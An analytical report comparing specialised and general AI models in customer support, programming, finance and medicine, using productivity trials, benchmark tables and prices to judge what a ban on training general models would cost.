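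Companies use both frontier models and smaller specialised ones. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the developers of 20 AI agents in various industries between April and November 2025. Seventeen of the 20 agents used closed models, mostly the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and 14 were built without further training. Developers said that tuning took a lot of work and had to be repeated whenever a better model came out. They preferred to write careful instructions, and 16 of the 20 agents followed a workflow set in advance. Most of these products were therefore general models that developers had restricted to a narrow job through instructions and workflows. The sample is small and not limited to customer support.

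Some large support businesses have since moved towards specialised models. Intercom sells an automated support agent called Fin. By 2024 it had switched Fin from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude, and Fortune (2024) reported that Fin resolved 51% of requests. In 2026 Intercom replaced Claude with its own model, Fin Apex. According to company figures reported by VentureBeat, Apex resolves 73.1% of requests, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The lead is only two points and the figures come from the seller, so they are weak evidence that the specialised model is better. Together with the T-Tech trial, though, they make it plausible that a specialised model can at least match general ones.

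Intercom made Apex by further training an open general model on its support conversations, according to Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training*. Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, called the initial training of such models "kind of a commodity now", but Apex still depends on someone doing that training.

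## Programming: specialised code models and general models

In programming, the specialised model came first. In 2021 the code-hosting company GitHub launched Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as programmers type. It ran on Codex, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning its GPT language models on public code, a method described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Codex was therefore narrow by adaptation, like Intercom's Apex. Many coding tools have since moved to general models, so programming offers evidence on both kinds of model.

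### The Copilot trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 professional programmers through a freelancing website and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. A randomly chosen group had GitHub Copilot. Programmers in that group took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took. The estimate is rough because there were so few participants (the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%). The task was also close to ideal for a program that completes code, because programmers have published many small web servers and the participants had no existing code to fit in with.

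The gain in ordinary work was smaller. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed field experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a third, unnamed large company. Each company gave a randomly chosen group of developers access to Copilot before the others. Across all 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, where a completed task was a "pull request", a set of changes that a developer proposes to add to the shared code. The confidence interval is wide even with this many people, from about 6% to 46%, because output varies so much from week to week. As in customer support, the less experienced workers gained more.

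Pull requests differ in size and value, and GitHub kept updating Copilot during these years, so the 26% gain is only a loose estimate of what a model like Codex was worth. Still, that is sizeable for a tool that did little besides complete code.

### METR's slowdown and its update

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in 2025 with more advanced tools. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or barred AI for each of 246 tasks on their own projects. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's general Claude models. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

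METR's result doesn't mean general models were worse than Codex. Its participants knew their large, mature projects well, so they had less to gain from suggestions than a freelancer starting from an empty file. They also spent time checking and correcting what the AI wrote.

By early 2026 the estimates had moved towards a speed-up. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and they now needed 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more). The 47 new recruits needed 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing.

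Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, though METR thinks the drop in pay from $150 in the first trial also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most biases the estimate against AI. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take four hours with or without AI, and five that take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the average from 12 hours to three. If the developer submits only the first five, the experiment shows no effect.

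Unfinished work probably adds to the bias. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. If developers gave up on the longest of these tasks, working without AI would look faster than it is. The recorded times are also hard to interpret, because developers who use AI agents often do something else while they wait. METR therefore regards its figures as a likely lower bound on the speed-up, although it says only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing.

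A reanalysis of the same data supports this reading. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can tell in advance where AI will help, the tasks they hold back are probably the ones where it would save the most time.

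Gains appear to be much larger inside AI companies. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when an agent can easily write three lines where a person would write one. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

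Direct comparisons between specialised and general models come instead from programming contests and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

### A contest specialist and its successor

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares general models with o1-ioi, a system built specifically for the International Olympiad in Informatics, where school students write programs to solve hard algorithmic puzzles. OpenAI started from o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, and trained it further on difficult programming problems. The resulting system wrote 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of a problem. It then ran them on test inputs it had also written, grouped programs with identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 solutions, the limit for human contestants.

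Each layer of specialisation helped in simulated contests on CodeForces, a competitive programming website:

| System | CodeForces rating | Share of competitors beaten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, also discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection method | 2214 | 98% |
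| o3, the next general model | 2724 | 99.8% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the middle of the field. OpenAI later tested o3 on the same six problems with a much simpler method. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 solutions, and the engineers submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. It scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned some of the checks that engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi, such as writing a slow but reliable solution and comparing a faster one with it.

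This victory is limited evidence for generality, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more computation than o1, and the version that took the Olympiad problems had also learned from newer data. With the base model held fixed, specialisation raised the rating by 541 points. The specialised model lost only to a stronger general model that appeared within months. Specialised methods can also still make up for a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought gpt-oss-120b, an openly available general model, to gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad with a similar method of generating, grouping and ranking solutions.

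OpenAI has since stopped making separate coding models. The last was GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. Its general successor, GPT-5.4, was about equally good at programming. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that it scored 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software problems, against 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work done through a command line, the older coding model scored slightly higher, 77.3% against 75.1%. A company that has to train a frontier model anyway evidently has little reason to maintain a second one for code, but this reasoning does not apply to companies without a frontier model.

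### Specialised coders against the frontier in 2026

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, made its SWE-2 model from Kimi K3, a very large open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. K3 is a general model, although Moonshot had already trained it heavily in coding. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares both models with GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's frontier models. Seven weeks later, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported how all three did on a harder test.

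| Test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra | SWE-2 relative to Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 89.9% | 103% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% | 99% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 94% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 42.8% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 57.9% | 47% |

SWE-2 roughly matches Astra on the easier tests but gets about half Astra's score on the two hardest. Another general model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored even higher than Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, with 45.5%. The result is fairly credible because Cognition has no obvious motive to publish a test that makes its own product look this bad.

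In FrontierCode, an agent has to fix a real problem in an open-source project. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that hidden tests check the fix and that the project's maintainers write criteria for whether they would accept it. A fix that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and puts more weight on requirements that the instructions leave out, such as checking similar parts of a program for a bug that a user reported in one part.

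SWE-2 falls just as far behind on Terminal-Bench 4, which spells out its requirements at length. In Cognition's example, the agent has to speed up a program for comparing networks by a factor of at least 5,000, and the instructions even describe the hidden tests. This is evidence against the idea that SWE-2 lags because its specialised training left it bad at working out what users want. K3 is more general than SWE-2 but does worse on both of the hard tests.

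Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the base model. Cognition's extra training added between 4.5 and 6.2 points on every test in the table, but before that training K3 was 25 points behind Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 and 36 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4. Other general models also did much worse on the new FrontierCode, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. Nobody has published the same experiment with Astra as the base, but on this evidence a coding specialist made from Astra would probably be very good.

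If most programming is routine, a model that scores half as high as another because it fails the hardest tasks might still provide far more than half the value. It might provide less than half if developers can't tell which of its changes to trust.

### Price

Specialised coders have competed mainly on price. Cognition found that SWE-2 cost 64% less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 while scoring within a point of it, and about a quarter as much as Astra. Cursor, the company behind the editor of the same name, reports an even larger saving for its own model, Composer 2.5. These are some results from its CursorBench 3.1, which uses tasks from real sessions in the editor:

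| Model | Kind | Score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | general | 31.9% | $0.87 |
| Composer 2.5 | specialised, made from Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | general | 62.6% | $3.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (maximum effort) | general | 64.8% | $11.02 |
| Claude Fable 5 (maximum effort) | general | 72.9% | $18.02 |

Composer 2.5 scored twice as high as the model it came from, and did about as well as GPT-5.5 for less than a sixth of the cost. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says Cursor built the previous version by training Kimi K2.5 further on data with an emphasis on code, then using reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the Cursor editor. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

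Composer does much worse on a competitor's test. In *SWE-1.7*, a Cognition announcement, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) reported 25.6% for Composer 2.5 on FrontierCode 1.1, compared with 43.0% for GPT-5.5. Neither company is neutral, but specialised models often do best in the setting they were trained for. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, found this with their own small bug-detection model, which they scored from 0 to 1, penalising both missed bugs and false alarms. Training closed the model's 0.09 gap with Claude Opus 4.6 on the kinds of case it had trained on, but only narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29 on unfamiliar cases.

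Specialised models may not keep their price advantage either. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a mid-range general model, at half the price of its predecessor. It costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, according to a price list by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), while Astra and Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. Composer 2.5 is cheaper than all three at $0.50 and $2.50, but OpenAI's small general model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 and $0.50. Cognition plotted scores against cost for FrontierCode 2.0, and all the models it singled out as good value were general (Opus 5.5, Sol, Luna and Anthropic's Haiku).

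A small specialised model isn't always cheap to run. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, did very well for its size on SWE-rebench, a regularly updated ranking, in early 2026. But many hosting companies gave no discount for text the model had already processed, which coding agents send again and again, so its cost per problem was close to that of the general model GLM-5.

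### What a model learns from material other than code

There are still good reasons to think that breadth helps a programmer. Requests arrive in ordinary language, and programs usually deal with a subject other than programming. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested frontier models on ten tasks from companies' private code, such as billing customers correctly and calculating taxes. The top model, Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. An agent can fail at this kind of work by applying the wrong tax rule, even if its code has no other errors. Programmers also look things up, and GPT-5.4 beat its specialised predecessor more clearly at this than at coding. OpenAI reports that it scored 82.7% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, compared with 77.3% for its predecessor.

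Controlled experiments, which vary only the training data, have given mixed results on whether general training improves code models. Chen and colleagues trained versions of Codex from GPT and from scratch. Starting from GPT made training faster but, to their surprise, didn't improve the final model, perhaps because they had so much code. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues found a larger benefit in *Code Llama* (2023). They trained Meta's general model Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, most of them code, and trained an identical model from scratch on the same data. By the end, the model trained from scratch predicted its training text only as well as the other had about halfway through, so the general training had saved roughly 240 billion tokens of training on code.

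Training on code also seems to help models with tasks other than programming. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained small language models with and without code. Adding code improved their scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%. A law that made developers keep code and other text apart would therefore probably make both kinds of model somewhat worse. It is hard to say how much worse, because all three experiments used models far smaller than current ones, and none tested agents on long tasks.

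A model trained only on code can still learn some English, since public code includes comments and documentation. AlphaCode, a 2022 system from DeepMind, was trained only on public code and contest problems, yet it could read problem statements in English and ranked near the middle of human competitors on CodeForces. DeepMind built its successor, AlphaCode 2, on the general model Gemini. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and reached the 85th percentile. DeepMind had also improved other parts of the system, so the gain can't all be attributed to Gemini.

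### What programmers would keep

Under a ban on training general models, programmers would probably keep good code completion. Starting from GPT did not improve Codex's final performance, so a model trained only on code could plausibly have delivered much of the 26% gain in the company trials. Programmers would lose a large part of what agents have added since then, though the size of that loss is a guess because nobody seems to have built a modern agent from code alone. Existing open models such as Kimi K3 would reduce the loss for a while.

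If the law allowed developers to build specialised models from general ones, the result would depend on who had access to the best general models. A specialised model built from K3 is good enough for much everyday work but falls well short on the hardest tasks. OpenAI could start from its own frontier models, and its GPT-5.3-Codex was almost as good at code as the general model that replaced it.

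GPT-5.3-Codex also shows that a model labelled a "coding model" may be good at other work. GDPval tests models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, including sales presentations and accounting spreadsheets. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex matched or beat human professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, the same as GPT-5.2, a general model. A regulator who approved GPT-5.3-Codex as a narrow system for programmers would also have approved a capable office assistant.

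## Finance: BloombergGPT, GPT-4 and small single-task models

Cursor and Cognition built their specialized coding models on general models that another company had trained. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news through its Terminal, trained a specialized finance model from scratch. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) presented that model in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Researchers soon compared the two and also tested small models that each do only one financial task, which beat both on several tasks.

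### Bloomberg's half-general specialist

BloombergGPT has 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Bloomberg assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text, such as Wikipedia, books and computer code, and used 569 billion of them in training. General text therefore made up 49% of the training material. The financial text was also broad, since 298 billion of its tokens came from web pages with some relevance to finance. Only 14 billion came from company filings and 5 billion from Bloomberg's own writing.

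Bloomberg chose this mixture because it wanted one model for many tasks, mostly in finance. The resulting model is much less narrow than AlphaFold or a chess program, and it can write text on any subject. Training BloombergGPT took about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is above the European Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, so a ban on training general models might well have stopped Bloomberg too.

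Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models of the time: GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 points on five public financial tests. BLOOM, the best of the others, averaged 54.4 despite being more than three times as large. The lead was much bigger on Bloomberg's own sentiment tests, which ask whether a text is good or bad news for a company. A model learns from financial text that, for example, investors may welcome a headline about cutting 10,000 jobs, even though it sounds bad. Those tests used the kinds of documents that Bloomberg had trained on, so they probably favor its model somewhat. The paper left out published scores for small single-task models because their developers had tested them under different conditions.

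### GPT-4 against both kinds of specialist

*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) included those small models. Li, Chan and colleagues, from Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan, tested OpenAI's models on eight public datasets.

Six of the eight tests use the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of a program's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds):

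F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a contract mentions 16 companies, and a program marks ten names, eight of them correctly. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%, so its F1 score is about 62 out of 100. Where a task has several categories, the researchers averaged the scores across them. For the last two tests in the table, the score is the percentage of correct answers.

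| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Single-task model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of financial news (PhraseBank) | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment of news and short posts (FiQA) | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets about shares | – | 72.1 | 72.0 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Named entities in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Relations between entities in company filings | – | 46.9 | 56.3 |
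| Questions about accounts (FinQA) | – | 78.0% | 68.9% |
| Conversational questions about accounts (ConvFinQA) | 43.4% | 76.5% | 61.2% |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks for which both had scores. It led by 35 points on PhraseBank and by 33 on conversational questions, which require a model to find figures in an earnings report, calculate with them and use context from the previous question. BloombergGPT won only on named entity recognition, which means marking the people, organisations and places in a text.

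Accounts of this comparison often leave out the small models in the last column, which clearly beat GPT-4 on headlines, named entities and relation extraction (working out how two entities in a sentence are connected). BERT, a small language model from 2018, did best on headlines after fine-tuning on that one task. The best result on named entities came from a conditional random field, a simpler statistical method that predates modern language models and labels each word based partly on its neighbours. It was trained on part of a collection of eight agreements, about 55,000 words in all, and beat GPT-4 by 26 points.

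The same method scored 17.2 when it was trained on a standard collection of non-financial text. GPT-4 scored 36.1 without any examples. A company that relies on this method has to label new training examples for each new kind of document, while a general model gives a mediocre result straight away.

Some of these differences probably come from labelling rules rather than understanding. Wu and colleagues give the invented headline "Bloomberg: Mr. Musk adds new features to Twitter and comments on China" as an example. Depending on the rules, "Bloomberg" may or may not count as an entity, and the person's name may be marked as "Mr. Musk" or just "Musk". A model trained on labelled agreements learns the rules from many examples, whereas GPT-4 had to infer them from 20. So the 26-point gap exaggerates how much better the small model reads contracts, although a bank that wants its own rules followed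 would still benefit from the small model's advantage.

FinQANet, a single-task model for questions about accounts, did better than ChatGPT on FinQA as a whole. But on questions that took more than two steps of calculation, it got 23% right and ChatGPT got 32%. The general models weren't reliable either. In one case, ChatGPT found three correct figures in a report but got their sum wrong by a billion dollars. Human experts answered 91% of FinQA questions correctly.

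### Why the comparison with BloombergGPT is rough

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but it is almost certainly much larger than BloombergGPT, and Li and colleagues suggest that size may explain its lead. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers, while BloombergGPT had mainly learned to predict the next piece of text. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its FinQA score from about 69% to 78%, and Bloomberg's researchers deliberately avoided such prompts.

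BloombergGPT wasn't publicly available, so Li and colleagues took its scores from Bloomberg's paper. Each team chose its own test examples for the sentiment tasks, and the headline data had nine categories for BloombergGPT but six for GPT-4. That difference could easily explain GPT-4's 3.8-point lead on headlines.

GPT-4's 33-point lead on conversational questions is harder to dismiss. Both teams used the same public questions, and GPT-4 did the harder version of the task. On follow-up questions, BloombergGPT had the correct answers to the earlier ones, whereas GPT-4 had only its own answers, including any mistakes.

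A cleaner experiment would compare one general model before and after training on financial text. Bloomberg's comparison with OPT comes closest, since OPT has 66 billion parameters and little special training in finance. The two papers suggest that training on financial text improves a model of a given size, but that using a much stronger general model improves results more on tasks that involve reasoning. Specialised coding models showed much the same pattern.

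### Labelling tools since 2023

Small models are still good at sorting and labelling text. In *FinBERT2*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a descendant of BERT on 32 billion tokens of Chinese financial text. They then fine-tuned it separately for five jobs, including sorting reports by industry and finding company names, using between 664 and 4,000 labelled examples for each. These models beat leading general models, including GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by about 10% to 12% on average. They also cost far less to run, which matters to a firm that labels millions of documents.

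Xu and colleagues, who don't want to replace general models, also built a tool that finds relevant passages in financial documents for a general model to use when answering questions. It beat OpenAI's best comparable search model by an average of 4.2%. Some of the researchers work for a financial technology company, and the general models they tested are now old. Current models may have caught up on some of these tasks, but the cost advantage has probably lasted longer.

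The best labelling tool may itself come from a general model. *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) reports that small versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek did better after fine-tuning than FinBERT, an earlier finance-specific model that performed poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Lian (2026), in *Instruction Finetuning Llama3-8B Model Using LoRA for Financial Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on a dataset of only 1,693 sentences and reached an F1 score of 89.4. GPT-4's poor results were on a different dataset, so this score doesn't show how much better Llama would have done there.

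### Financial reasoning in 2026

Developers still make larger language models for finance. *FIRE* (2026) presents a new model, XuanYuan 4.0, and a set of financial tests. Such models did poorly on another set of tests, *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), where OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 61.5% across a range of financial tasks and the best finance-specific model averaged 35.7%. A general Qwen model the same size as the finance-specific one scored 5.6 points higher.

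*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which tested whether models could find mistakes in financial documents, attributes finance models' weak results to their base models. Dianjin-R1-7B, a finance model built on Qwen2.5, did better than its base model but had an F1 score of only 15.8. Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size from the next generation, scored 40.0. Dianjin-R1-7B had been trained on other financial tasks, such as answering questions and summarising, but this apparently didn't teach it to find errors. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier research, which found that financial training helps a lot with classification, sentiment and named entities but doesn't close the gap with frontier models on complex reasoning. These finance models were all built on fairly weak base models, so their results don't show how well one built on a frontier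 model would do.

General models have improved quickly at the work of junior analysts. In the original *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), in which models use search tools to answer questions about companies, the best model got 46.8% right. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4% on a later version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, in May 2026. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* raised the difficulty to the level expected of a second- or third-year investment banker. The leading model in June, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 57.9%.

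In the June results, the best models scored above 70% on comparing a company's earnings with forecasts, but no model scored above 23% on building financial models or on working out what buyers had paid in past takeovers. In April, *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark by Kensho and S&P Global, had also found that human experts followed instructions better than AI agents when building financial models. These tasks require many linked calculations, so an early mistake can make the later ones wrong.

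The best recent evidence for specialisation comes from a different benchmark with the same name, *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026). It has 220 investment research questions, and financial experts wrote 11,543 criteria for marking the answers. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues work for Samaya AI, which sells a research system to investors. Some of the systems tested had only a web search, while others had a set of finance tools, including a search of American company filings, a source of share prices and a calculator.

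| System | Tools | Criteria met | Model cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | web search | 20.7% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | finance tools | 43.5% | $2.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | web search | 33.0% | $1.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | finance tools | 45.0% | $2.61 |
| Kimi K3 | finance tools | 46.4% | $0.90 |
| Claude Fable 5 | finance tools | 49.2% | $4.06 |
| Samaya, high effort | Samaya's own | 56.0% | $1.81 |

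Finance tools more than doubled GPT-5.5's score and added 12 points to Opus 4.8's, but didn't raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Samaya's system scored highest and cost less than half as much as Fable 5. Evidently a specialised product can beat a frontier model using ordinary tools, at least on this test.

There are good reasons to discount Samaya's lead. The company wrote the questions, and it kept about 4,300 others from the same process for internal development and later releases, so it could practise on very similar material. Its cost figures leave out the private index of documents its system searches. The system also combines custom models with special tools, and the results don't show how much each contributed. The evidence for specialised tools is stronger than for specialised models, because the table compares the same general models with and without the tools.

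The questions also show how broad a finance product has to be. A system that understood only accounting would be little use for two of them. One is a request for large biotechnology companies with late-stage drug trials, ranked by how much analysts disagree about their share prices. The other is about what four electricity companies have said about growing demand.

### What banks and data firms use

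Wayne Barlow, Bloomberg's head of Terminal products, called BloombergGPT a research model that is "not used at all in any of our products", according to A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap* from April 2026. ASKB, the Terminal's conversational assistant, instead combines commercial, openly available and small custom models. Bloomberg chooses whichever works best for each step, and sometimes needs a small one for speed. It made ASKB generally available in October 2026, according to its announcement *Dernière évolution d'ASKB* (2026).

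Cost may be one reason for this choice. *FinGPT* (2023) estimated that the computing time to train BloombergGPT cost $2.67 million, and pointed out that a finance model goes out of date quickly. Bloomberg could afford to pay that again, but a company has little reason to if it can switch to a better general model every few months.

Similarly, other firms often use general models to read specialised data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) reports that owners of financial data such as LSEG and PitchBook supply both OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-ups such as Rogo and Hebbia, which automate analysts' work, sell to the same banks as Bloomberg. Third Bridge, which sells transcripts of interviews with industry experts, offers them through Bloomberg's ASKB as well as ChatGPT and Claude.

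### Which financial tasks would survive

If training general models were banned, financial firms would still have good tools for judging sentiment, sorting headlines, finding names and extracting relations. A conditional random field needs no base model. BERT learned from general text, but a sensible law would probably allow it because it can't hold a conversation and its training took far less computation than the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. Systems that score loans or detect card fraud don't need a language model, so they would be unaffected.

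Such a ban would do much more damage to investment research. Firms could still use a model like FinQANet to answer simple questions about accounts. FinQANet was 80% to 88% as accurate as GPT-4 on the two 2023 tests, but it did badly on multi-step questions, and general models have improved a great deal since. For comparing companies across many documents, looking for investments and drafting reports, the best substitute would be an analyst with a search tool. Existing open models could fill the gap for a while, as they could in programming.

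If the law allowed specialists made from general models, most of this work could probably continue. Kimi K3, an open general model, met 94% as many of Samaya's criteria as Fable 5 when both had the same finance tools, and under such a law a developer could turn it into a finance specialist. The poor results of today's finance models suggest that the base model would have to be good. Banks already buy single-purpose products with general models inside them, so finance would lose very little under a law that allowed these products, provided it counted "investment research" as a single purpose.

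These studies measured accuracy, not hours saved, so the money at stake is harder to estimate. Labelling a headline takes a person seconds, while experts took a median of 20 to 60 minutes, depending on difficulty, to answer each question in one set from Vals AI. Small models could already label financial text before GPT-4 appeared, so much of the benefit of automated labelling isn't a gain from general models. Most of the value general models have added in finance is therefore probably in research and analysis, where a ban on training them would do the most harm.

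## Medicine: clinical AI tools against general frontier models

Medicine offers a comparison similar to that of BloombergGPT and GPT-4. In 2023 Google presented Med-PaLM 2, a general language model it had trained further for medicine, which did very well on medical exam questions. Later that year Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got higher scores from GPT-4 without further training, just by carefully writing the prompts, meaning the instructions and worked examples that a model receives with each question.

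The result showed that a strong general model could perform well without special medical training. As with BloombergGPT, it didn't show whether such training helps, because the two models differed in many other ways. A better test compares a medical model with the base model it was built from, and there are many such comparisons in medicine.

### Medical models and their own base models

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compares ten medical language models with their base models. Developers had made the medical models by taking open general models, such as Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and training them further on medical text, often research articles. Each pair had the same design and size, so the two models differed only in medical training.

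Some of the tests measured medical knowledge, as exams do. Others used clinical notes, the records doctors write about their patients, which are full of jargon and grammatical errors and don't read much like journal articles. In two of the note tests, the model had to work out what an abbreviation stood for.

Jeong and colleagues also tuned the prompts separately for each model, because small changes in layout can greatly affect a model's answers. For each model and test, they tried up to 110 combinations of question format and worked examples on a separate set of questions, then used the best combination on the test itself. They counted a win only when the difference in accuracy was too large to attribute to chance.

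On clinical-note questions with three worked examples, the medical models beat their base models in eight comparisons (26.7%), tied in five (16.7%) and lost in 17 (56.7%). These results cover only 30 comparisons (ten pairs of models on three tests). On knowledge questions with three examples, the medical models won 12.4% of comparisons, tied 49.4% and lost 38.2%.

The separate tuning matters because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. Jeong and colleagues compared Llama 2 with Clinical-Camel, a medical model made from it. When both models used prompts chosen to suit Clinical-Camel, Clinical-Camel won 54.5% of the knowledge comparisons and lost none. When Llama 2 had its own prompts, Clinical-Camel won none and lost 36.4%. Yet on one of these tests, the best formats for the two models differed mainly in punctuation, with asterisks around the word "Question" in one and hash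 signs before it in the other.

Developers who publish a medical model will naturally find prompts that work for it, and may spend less time finding prompts for the older model it is supposed to beat. On knowledge questions without worked examples, the medical models won 9% of comparisons under the fair procedure. They won 74.2% when prompts were chosen only for the medical models and every difference in accuracy counted as a win or a loss.

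Some of the medical models had trouble giving an answer in the required form, so the 17 losses don't necessarily mean that medical training destroyed knowledge. When the researchers forced every model to choose one of the answer letters, the medical models lost 43.3% of the clinical-note comparisons and won 33.3%.

Jeong and colleagues also found a small benefit from medical training after fine-tuning both models in each pair on practice questions for each test. The medical models won 53.8% of the knowledge comparisons and lost none, but their average gain in accuracy was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties. Perhaps the base models had already been trained on much of the same medical literature, and more training on it was poor preparation for hospital notes.

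Keng and Sun (2026) found a similar result in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, a later study that tested Llama 3.1 8B and a medical version of it on terms from patients' records. When the models had to pick a term's definition from five options, the general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a gap too small to show which is better. When they had to decide whether a term was jargon, the general model got 58.8% right and the medical one 53.1%, hardly better than guessing. The medical model tended to call everything in a clinical note jargon, and was more confident when it was wrong.

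### Better results from newer medical models

These findings may partly reflect how people used to make medical models. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on up to 30 medical tests and found that recent medical models usually improved on their base models. They ranked models by win rate, a weighted average of how often each model beats the others. Some tests, such as multiple-choice questions and dosage calculations, have definite answers, while AI judges mark the answers to the open-ended ones.

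| Medical model | Base model | Type of test | Base model's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | definite answers | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | definite answers | 0.461 | 0.502 |
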